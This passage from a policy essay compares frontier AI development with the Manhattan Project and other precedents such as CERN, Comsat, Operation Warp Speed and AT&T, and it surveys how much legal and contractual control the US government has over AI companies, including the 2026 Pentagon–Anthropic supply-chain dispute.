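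In 2020 it was still reasonable to think that only a government could afford AI development on the scale of the Manhattan Project, since no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year to spend. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4% of US output in their peak years. They put the equivalent at about $80 billion a year and considered such an effort "effectively beyond the means of the private sector".

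Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft now plan to spend about nine times that sum in a single year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that, after their third-quarter results, they expected capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026. In February, *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) put the forecast at about $650 billion. The increase since then is roughly as large as the annual budget that Levin and Maas had in mind.

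The simpler of two ways to compare AI spending with the cost of the bomb is to adjust for inflation. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* puts the project's total cost at about $2 billion in 1945, or $36 billion today, and calculates that the AI industry spends this much every 19 days. Using the newer forecasts, it takes about 18 days ($36 billion ÷ $730 billion × 365).

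Adjusting for prices makes the bomb look cheaper than it was, because the country that paid for it had a much smaller economy. The other way is to compare shares of output:

- The bomb project took about 0.4% of US output in its peak year.
- The four companies' plans come to about 2.3% of US output in 2026 ($730 billion ÷ $32 trillion).
- The companies' share is therefore nearly six times as large (2.3 ÷ 0.4).

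The $32 trillion is a rounded estimate, but using $31 trillion or $33 trillion would make little difference to the comparison, since the companies' share would be 2.4% or 2.2%. The project's entire cost of $1.89 billion was about 0.8% of US output in 1944. The same share today would be about $270 billion, which the four companies will spend in about four and a half months, not 18 days.

Not all of the money goes to training AI. The companies also run cloud services for ordinary businesses, and Meta runs social networks. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish finance site Hisse.net, lists chips, servers, buildings, electrical equipment, cooling and high-speed networks among the costs. Much of the equipment is imported, so the spending adds less to US output than its size suggests, as Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026)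 explains. The 2.3% therefore indicates the scale of the spending rather than its share of the economy.

Even so, training would need to make up only about 18% of the total to match the bomb project's peak-year share, because 0.4% of $32 trillion is $128 billion. The total also leaves out other data-centre builders such as SpaceX, which alone planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

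So lack of money is no longer a good reason for the state to take over. It could become one again if investors lose patience, a risk DuPont did not face at Hanford. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. The four companies together lost about $900 billion in market value after announcing their results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that even such profitable firms can no longer pay for their plans out of their own earnings.

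### A weapon for one buyer and a technology for everyone

The Army wanted one product, the atomic bomb, and was its only customer. An AI company can sell the same model to a hospital, a law firm, a school and an army. Economists call a technology with such varied uses a general-purpose technology. Hatz finds that scholars mostly avoid the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because so much of AI has nothing to do with weapons.

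In 1946 Congress could put all bomb material and nearly all the plants that made it under government ownership without disturbing many people, because hardly any civilians used either. If Congress did the same to AI, it would either take a working tool away from millions of users or make the government their supplier. The Manhattan Project is therefore a weak argument for nationalising the whole AI industry.

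The Manhattan Project is a better precedent for AI systems that nobody intends to sell widely. If a company concludes that a model is too dangerous for general release, the government may be one of very few suitable customers, and their relationship starts to resemble the Army's with its contractors. Such systems would be a small part of the industry, though possibly the most important part.

In War on the Rocks, Gibbons argues that if advanced AI models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they should have the same "surety" as nuclear warheads. The Pentagon uses this word for keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Nuclear states guard their weapons physically and build in systems to prevent unauthorised use. AI companies, however, make their money by distributing their models quickly and widely, which works against this kind of control. Gibbons doubts that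 such surety is possible now that the models have spread so far.

### Scarce material and copyable weights

Most of the Manhattan Project's budget went to making uranium-235 and plutonium. A country that stole the bomb's design still needed an industry to make the material. Klaus Fuchs passed the design to the Soviet Union during the war, but the Soviets did not test a bomb until 1949.

A thief who copies an AI model's weights needs only computers to run it. No law could make the government the sole owner of weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The post-war system of control, which relied on the government owning the dangerous material, therefore works badly once others have copied a model's weights.

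It works better before then. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. Several of the works that Hatz reviewed propose controlling chips in the way governments control uranium. One of them, by Girish Sastry and colleagues, also notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that the release of trained weights has no real nuclear equivalent. A thief can keep using a stolen model, but control over chips can still limit their ability to build a better one, which takes a large supply of chips.

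### Secrecy and published research

Physicists began withholding papers on fission before the Army took over, and the project stayed secret until Hiroshima. AI researchers, by contrast, have published their basic methods for decades. Frontier companies now publish less about their best models, but they cannot withdraw what is already published, and employees take a lot of knowledge with them when they change jobs. According to the Washington Examiner, nearly all the leading teams trace back to Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

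A secret AI project would struggle to build a long lead. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research at the end, so Ord advises against postponing that research.

The danger that secrecy poses to internal dissent does carry over, and Common Dreams emphasises it in its case against a second Manhattan Project. La Nación compares Szilard's petition to Truman, which became public only in 1961, with "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement that anyone could read at once. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the statement, including the head of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the government to build the technical tools needed to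 slow down automated AI development. A state project that classified its staff's work would leave them in Szilard's position, unable to make their objections public.

Secrecy also affects what each side knows about its rival. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) notes that Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb in June 1942, because his advisers expected it to take three or four years and he needed the labour and materials elsewhere. The US Army took charge of its own programme that same month and spent more than two years racing Germany, which had already dropped out.

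China's progress in AI is easier to see, because its companies release many of their models. La Nación cites a US government estimate that the best Chinese models are nine months behind. A secret military programme would be harder to judge, so the 1942 mistake is still a useful warning for anyone who assumes there is a race. The US Department of Energy assumed one in a post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN".

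### A bomb and a moving target

The bomb project had a clear technical goal, and everyone at the New Mexico test could tell that they had reached it. AI has no equivalent goal. La Nación reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed his audience to the era of AGI when he presented the company's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. No single test could prove that AGI had arrived, and companies would keep building better models even if one did.

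People accept emergency powers more easily when those powers will end once the job is done. AI development has no natural end, so a government that took charge of it might never have to give up control. This weakens the case for copying the wartime arrangement, but strengthens the lesson from late 1944, when the project lost its original purpose and nobody had to decide again whether to continue. An AI programme would need a legal expiry date, because nothing else would prompt anyone to reconsider it.

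Levin and Maas raise a related problem about when to start. They use "surface area" to mean how easily people can divide a scientific problem into parts and work on them all at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its output on nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the parts were. By 1942 scientists knew the parts, including enrichment, metallurgy, and the explosives that compress the core. Levin and Maas call the period after this point a "runway", during which more money can speed up the work.

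Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that AGI had probably not reached its runway, partly because rich technology companies were not investing as if it had. By that test, things look very different now. But investors and governments can be wrong. From 1983 to 1993, the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on what people would now call AGI, long before anyone knew how to build it. Levin and Maas also allow that AGI might never have a runway if it depends on one unpredictable discovery.

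### What the critics say

Many critics think the Manhattan Project and AI development differ too much to be worth comparing. *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an article in Mint, calls them "polar opposites" because the government initiated and oversaw the entire bomb project. The government also understood the science, which is true of Groves, Bush and their advisers but not of Congress. The article's more important point is that the same government went on to control nuclear technology after the war. Officials in 1946 were regulating something they had built, whereas officials today would have to learn about AI from the companies they were regulating.

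Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, accepts the comparison as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. A US president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of a frontier company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions. Impeachment and the 25th Amendment provide ways to remove a president, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, but nothing similar restrains the heads of these companies.

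These restraints on the president might not help much in a crisis, since a nuclear launch takes minutes and impeachment takes months. AI companies prepare a release over weeks, so a board or regulator with the authority to stop it would have a better chance of doing so than Congress would have of stopping a nuclear launch.

The historian Adam Tooze attacked the comparison more broadly in an October 2026 Financial Times column. In his view, linking AI to the Manhattan Project lends it urgency and tragedy but is also oddly reassuring, because people remember serious scientists who struggled with their consciences in a war against fascism. He sees the leading figures in AI as businessmen with huge conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk, people immediately suspected them of wanting regulations that would protect their market position.

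Tooze also argues that the politics have reversed. He sees the Manhattan Project as a model of industrial policy run by government experts. It opened an era of publicly funded university research, which the Trump administration and Elon Musk oppose. AI comes from a later period, when research had moved into companies. Those companies first funded it with their own cash and now increasingly rely on Wall Street.

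DuPont's refusal of profit and patents at Hanford supports Tooze's point about conflicts of interest, because no frontier AI company has offered anything similar. But the contrast applies mainly to the war years, since state leadership did not keep commercial motives out for long. Tooze notes that private contractors later received much of the $5.5 trillion that the United States spent on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, and that they tried to keep Washington worried enough to continue paying.

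Other critics object to using the comparison as a forecast. Opponents of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction replied that most technologies with great military value never had a Manhattan Project. Armies depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, but governments mostly buy these from private industry and keep secret only the last few steps of making a weapon. A foreign country can know all about power stations and still be unable to build a stealth bomber. If AI, like electricity, is a general input that becomes a weapon only after a lot of secret work, the government does not need to own the industry.

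This argument depends on how much work separates a model from a weapon. A bomb is dangerous once it is built, while electricity is not a weapon at all. AI looked more like electricity in 2024 than it does now. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been through a military development programme, and Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of what it could do without further development. But it doesn't follow that the government has to own the laboratories, because it could instead control access to the few models that are dangerous in this way.

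### What the defenders say

Levin and Maas reply that the essential similarities are "massive funding and strategic urgency", and that the comparison doesn't depend on a secret town in the desert. A government could quietly support private companies, and the work could take place at many sites, since computing needs less concentrated facilities than nuclear physics. This answers objections about the form of the project, but an analogy limited to money and urgency doesn't show who should own the result or make the decisions, so it cannot support state control by itself.

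Another defence is about national purpose. A book discussed in Magyar Nemzet's *Atombomba, algoritmus, Szilícium-völgy* (2026) argues that Oppenheimer's generation saw technology as a way to advance the American national project. Silicon Valley grew out of the 1970s counterculture, distrusted the state and built for consumers. The authors think this has left the United States vulnerable, because clever people work on whatever the stock market rewards. On this view, the Manhattan Project matters because it showed that a democratic state can direct its best engineers towards a common goal.

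The Manhattan Project proves that the American state could lead such a project in 1942, but not that it still can. The Washington Examiner describes a forecasting exercise by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, with six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. They saw advantages in government leadership but were sceptical that the government could directly manage a large project, because the people with the necessary skills work for private companies. Groves had the same problem and solved it with contracts. The precedent is therefore more encouraging for a government that wants to direct companies than for one that wants to replace them.

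Hatz's argument that a comparison can be useful without being close is probably the best defence of the precedent. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, examples of bold proposals and a record of mistakes. In 1946, for instance, the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected this proposal, the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, China has read recent American calls for an AI slowdown in much the same way. Rivals are unlikely to see a plan that freezes one country's lead as fair, whatever technology it covers.

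The comparison is already influencing legislation. La Nación reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban superintelligence, with up to twenty years in prison for violations. According to the bill's official summary, they took the penalties from the law against unauthorised development of nuclear weapons. This use of the analogy concerns only danger, where it is strongest. Even so, people disagree much more about the danger of AI than they did about that of the bomb after Hiroshima.

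### Four other precedents

Other arrangements come closer to AI in some respects. The four below shared control with companies, with allies or with both.

| Precedent | Who paid | Who owned it | Who decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, from 1954 | Member states, roughly in line with national income | Member states jointly | A council with one vote per state | Still running |
| Comsat, from 1963, and Intelsat, from 1964 | Comsat's shareholders; Intelsat's members | Comsat: telecoms companies and the public. Intelsat: its members | Comsat: a mostly private board. Intelsat: members, with votes weighted by investment | Lockheed Martin bought Comsat in 2000; Intelsat became a private company in 2001 |
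| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | US government, with some company money | Vaccine companies | Officials chose what to fund; the drug regulator decided what people could use | Two authorised vaccines within seven months, then a handover to a successor programme |
| AT&T as a regulated monopoly, 1913–1984 | Customers and shareholders | Shareholders | The company, with regulators controlling prices and services | Broken up after an antitrust case |

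CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that countries can share an expensive scientific project for decades without any of them dominating it. A small member has the same vote in the council as Germany. CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, took about ten years to build at an average of $475 million a year, according to Levin and Maas. The four technology companies now spend more than that annual amount per day on average.

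CERN's members have little reason to cheat each other, because its physics has almost no direct military or commercial value. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. In 1993 CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which was admirable, but an AI laboratory with the same rule would have to publish its weights. Bostrom (2025) adds in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that an AI laboratory with staff from all over the world would find it very hard to prevent theft. Such a laboratory also wouldn't stop companies and governments from running rival projects.

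Comsat and Intelsat combined private ownership with allied participation. In 1962 Congress decided that a new private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), would run America's part of a world satellite network. Some senators wanted public ownership and filibustered the bill. Comsat sold half its first shares to telecoms companies and half to the public. Each group elected six directors, and the president appointed another three.

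Comsat then represented the United States in Intelsat, an international consortium whose members invested, earned a return and voted largely according to their shares. Comsat managed the system and began with about 61% of the votes. Other members accepted this at first but pressed for more control, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. This is encouraging for an ally considering a junior role in an AI project, since the United States gave up its majority within a decade.

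But the United States had good commercial reasons to be generous. A telephone network becomes more valuable as more countries join, so America had little to lose by sharing it. A country with the best AI may gain more by keeping it to itself. Intelsat also failed to bring in the main rival. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries set up a competing system called Intersputnik. And three presidential appointees on a board of fifteen could not have stopped a dangerous product, a weakness that would matter much more for AI than it did for satellites.

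Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020, was the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The government shared the risk differently with each company. It funded Moderna's development and also ordered doses in advance. Pfizer paid for its own development, and the government promised $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses if the vaccine won authorisation. The companies kept their factories and most of the patents, and federal law protected them from most lawsuits, much as the indemnity had protected DuPont.

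The programme's most valuable lesson for AI is the separation of powers within the government. The Food and Drug Administration, rather than the officials who wanted vaccines quickly, decided whether they were safe enough. It required large clinical trials and authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020. The Manhattan Project had no such separation, since the Army both built the bomb and controlled the advice that reached the president.

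The model has two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, regulators knew how to test a vaccine by giving it to half the volunteers, giving the rest a placebo and counting the infections. No comparable trial exists to show that a general AI system is safe however people might use it. Second, the government's main tool was money, which drug companies needed because a vaccine might fail and the pandemic might end. AI companies can already raise hundreds of billions of dollars, so a promise to buy their product gives the government much less influence. It would have to offer something they cannot easily buy, such as land, electricity or legal protection.

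The telephone company AT&T is the longest test of private ownership under public control. In 1913 it made concessions to avoid an antitrust case, and over the next seventy years it ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. State and federal regulators approved its prices and allowed it a reasonable profit, and in return it faced little competition. In an early case of soft nationalisation, the government took over the network for a year from August 1918 but left the shares in private hands. Prices rose, and Congress returned control to the company.

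Regulators restricted AT&T's profit, prices and patents without owning the company. A 1956 settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly without royalties, and kept it out of most businesses outside telecommunications. The arrangement also funded Bell Labs, one of the most productive research laboratories in history.

AI would be much harder to regulate this way. A telephone regulator could check whether calls went through and what they cost, and the service changed slowly. Even then, regulators relied heavily on the company for information, and until 1968 they mostly let it stop customers from connecting other manufacturers' equipment. A protected AI monopoly would have the same advantages over its regulator, and its product would be much harder to inspect. Breaking up AT&T took from 1974, when the US government sued, until January 1984,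 which is longer than OpenAI has been releasing GPT models.

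## How much control do governments already have over frontier AI?

No regulator supervises American AI companies as closely as state and federal commissions once supervised AT&T. A company doesn't need a federal licence to train a frontier model or federal approval to release one. Yet during 2026 US officials got early access to new models, restricted access to an Anthropic model, and excluded Anthropic from military supply chains.

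Some of this control comes from laws, which bind companies whether or not they agree, and some comes from contracts, which companies can refuse to sign. The rest depends on promises that a company can drop without legal penalty, although it may not want to antagonize a government it needs for chips, electricity and permits.

### Information and release

The federal government's broadest legal demand for information about frontier AI lasted about fifteen months. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act requiring developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and disclose large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review recounts. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, probably more than any model had used at the time. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never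 finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Biden's order gave officials information but no power to delay a model that worried them. A later president could also cancel the order with a signature, so Congress would have had to pass a statute to make the reporting permanent.

Compliance with Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary. The White House withdrew one version in late May before issuing this slightly modified one. The order rejects licensing but encourages companies to give officials 30 days of early access to their models, which officials can use to run classified tests under confidentiality protections. The 2023 order was legally stronger, but officials would mostly have read the companies' own results, whereas under the 2026 order they can test a model themselves if the company lets them.

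Companies have mostly cooperated so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Microsoft all agreed to voluntary evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department. The department announced the last three agreements on a web page but took it down shortly afterwards. The Cairo Review attributes the removal to the sensitivity of the subject and the lack of a clear legal framework.

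The government-directed restriction on Claude Fable 5 is harder to classify, because it is still unclear who had the authority to impose it. Officials gave Anthropic no specifics about the suspected flaw in the model's safeguards, and a company in that position has no obvious way to appeal. Amazon reportedly helped raise the alarm, which suggests that a company supplying AI developers with computing power can also become their informal regulator. The Cairo Review predicts that some foreign customers will prefer Chinese models with published weights, because Washington cannot switch those off at short notice.

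California and the European Union have clearer powers over frontier AI than the US federal government. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. On paper, the Commission therefore has a better-defined right to stop an American model than the US federal government does, although only for European users.

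### The Pentagon as a customer

The US government also influences AI companies by deciding what to buy and on what terms. In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon first used this ordinary contractual power, then turned to much harsher measures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail.

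Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed analysing foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

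In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

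Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto, writing that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This argument from democratic authorisation has some force, since nobody elected Amodei to set limits on military policy. But a company that refuses to sell its product for a particular use does not stop the military from buying a different one, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

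On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

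Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and banned military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

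The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March. The next day, the under secretary who had written the four-page memorandum justifying it emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and a different court reviewed each designation.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
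|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures against Anthropic (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). In August, she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that the law gave Hegseth no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

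The technical evidence mattered a great deal in her court. The Pentagon had claimed in its memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and was left arguing that it could not trust the company.

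The D.C. Circuit also considered future versions of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's answer for the majority, that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic trains its preferences into each one. The majority accepted that the company meant well but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

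The judges also drew different conclusions from Claude's earlier refusals of some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Judge Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit treated refusals at one agency as evidence that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. Steptoe adds that the majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case concerned national security.

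On free speech, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term rather than for its views on AI policy. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of § 3252, but the two courts disagree about the reason for the exclusion.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought the 2018 law covered only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her worry seems well founded, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, almost any AI supplier could meet the definition of a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon could choose which to exclude after a contract dispute.

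The ruling is narrower than the measures Trump and Hegseth announced in February. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Contractors may still use Claude for unrelated business, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

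On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Gibbons's claim in War on the Rocks that the courts had deemed the label unlawful is true of the California ruling but not of the D.C.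 Circuit's.

Losing the government's business can hurt a supplier badly. Anthropic gave evidence that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the government also needed Anthropic. In April, while the dispute was in court, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the company's Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had begun using, according to news reports. Anthropic, like DuPont in 1942, had something the government could not easily get elsewhere, but it used that position to limit what the government could do with the product, which DuPont had not done.

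### Research partnership

The Genesis Mission, the federal programme for using AI in science, relies on funding and contracts. Trump launched it by ordering the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a single research platform. The department can choose the scientific problems and set conditions for users of its facilities. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

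These agreements give the government more say over the research it pays for than over the companies' own models. Companies lead few of the projects, and the roughly $5 billion budget is far too small to change what a frontier company trains for its main business. A company that disliked the terms could withdraw and lose very little revenue.

Genesis may still influence what AI companies can do later. The order requires policies on who owns and may license the programme's inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. The government could use these policies to keep some rights over a valuable discovery, as the Army did with patents during the Manhattan Project. But it would have to negotiate the terms with companies that have other ways to fund research.

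### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth's second threat, to use the Defense Production Act, would have been compulsion in the strict sense. The act lets the president impose and prioritise defence contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A separate part of the act lets the government collect information about industry, and Biden used it to justify the 2023 reporting requirement.

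The government could probably use the act to put its orders for computing power ahead of commercial customers' orders. It is less clear that it could make Anthropic remove its restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale or orders something it does not sell. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is a regular term, and that a Claude trained to obey every lawful military request is a different product. The government could reply that Congress wrote the act broadly and that a supplier should not be able to escape it by writing restrictive terms.

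No court has settled this argument for AI, since Hegseth did not carry out the threat. Much would depend on whether an order changed the terms of sale or the model's training. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means to enforce them. An order that overrode the contract might therefore get the Pentagon much of what it wanted without any retraining. Forcing researchers to build a new model would be far harder, for the same reason that the Army could not simply conscript DuPont's expertise.

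Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it every few years. Each renewal gives legislators a chance to decide whether a law written for steel and aircraft parts should apply to AI models.

### Could a president seize an AI company?

The Defense Production Act does not authorise the president to take over a company. Its original version allowed him to requisition certain property for defence, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

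In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without permission from Congress. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power to do so. Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes in 1947 and had chosen not to.

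In a separate opinion in *Youngstown* that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against what Congress wants. A surprise takeover of an AI company today would at best fall into the uncertain middle category. A new statute would give the president much stronger legal authority for a takeover, so *Youngstown* is a serious obstacle for a president acting alone but a minor one for a president with a majority in Congress.

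*Youngstown* also does little to restrain a president who uses pressure instead of seizure. Anthropic argued that Trump had exceeded his powers when he told every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin cited *Youngstown* in rejecting that claim, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked constitutional authority to do so. The company won on other grounds.

Even with Congress's approval, the government must pay "just compensation" under the Fifth Amendment when it takes private property for public use. This normally means the market price, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for each of the largest AI companies.

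Model weights are probably covered too, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. The same case suggests a way for the government to avoid paying. Monsanto had given a regulator data about its pesticides so that it could sell them. The court held that no taking occurred where the company knew, when it submitted the data, that the law allowed the regulator to use or disclose it. Congress could similarly make government access to a model a condition of some valuable permission, although courts might object if the condition had little to do with the permission.

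Courts are also reluctant to treat a restriction as a taking if the owner keeps a valuable business. This gives officials a financial reason to prefer regulating a company to owning it. Restricting a release for a few weeks would cost the Treasury almost nothing, while a formal takeover would be one of the most expensive purchases in American history.

### Buying a share

Buying part of a company is much cheaper than buying all of it but may bring very little control. The US government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel, mostly with money it had already promised the company in grants. According to Intel's August 2025 announcement, the government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The shares mainly entitle it to part of any gains.

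In early June 2026, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies, The Cairo Review reports. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would put 50% of AI companies' stock in public hands, far more than the 5% stake in each company that Altman has suggested. A holder with half the votes could block any resolution that needed a majority. No law gives the public a comparable stake in any frontier company.

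Owning even half of a company's shares might not be enough to choose its directors. Under structures adopted by 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of its directors. A bill that transferred shares without changing these arrangements could enrich the public without giving it much control.

Free-market groups such as the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute object to government shareholding in general. Scott Lincicome of Cato argued after the Intel deal that the company would increasingly make decisions for political rather than commercial reasons. Other companies might also buy Intel's chips to please the government, even if a rival's were better.

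Both concerns apply to AI, and political influence over a chatbot's answers could do more harm than political influence over a chip factory. A government that owned shares would also lose money whenever it delayed a dangerous model. The objection is weaker if an independent fund holds non-voting shares, because officials could not use them to influence the company, but those shares would also do nothing to make AI safer.

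### Promises and task forces

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it as it stands. A company that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might still break the general ban on deceptive business practices, and outside audits would make such a claim easier to check. A company that openly withdrew would probably face no legal consequences.

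The government has also set up bodies to decide what to do next. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. The force will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report, so its conclusions are due in early 2027.

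The Justice Department announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will enforce existing law, while Clayton's group can so far only consult and recommend. Neither has a new statutory power to approve or stop a model. Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected to Congress in November to investigate what technology companies did during the previous two years. Congress can subpoena documents and testimony, which would give it a stronger right to information than the June order gives the president.

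### The soft nationalisation thesis

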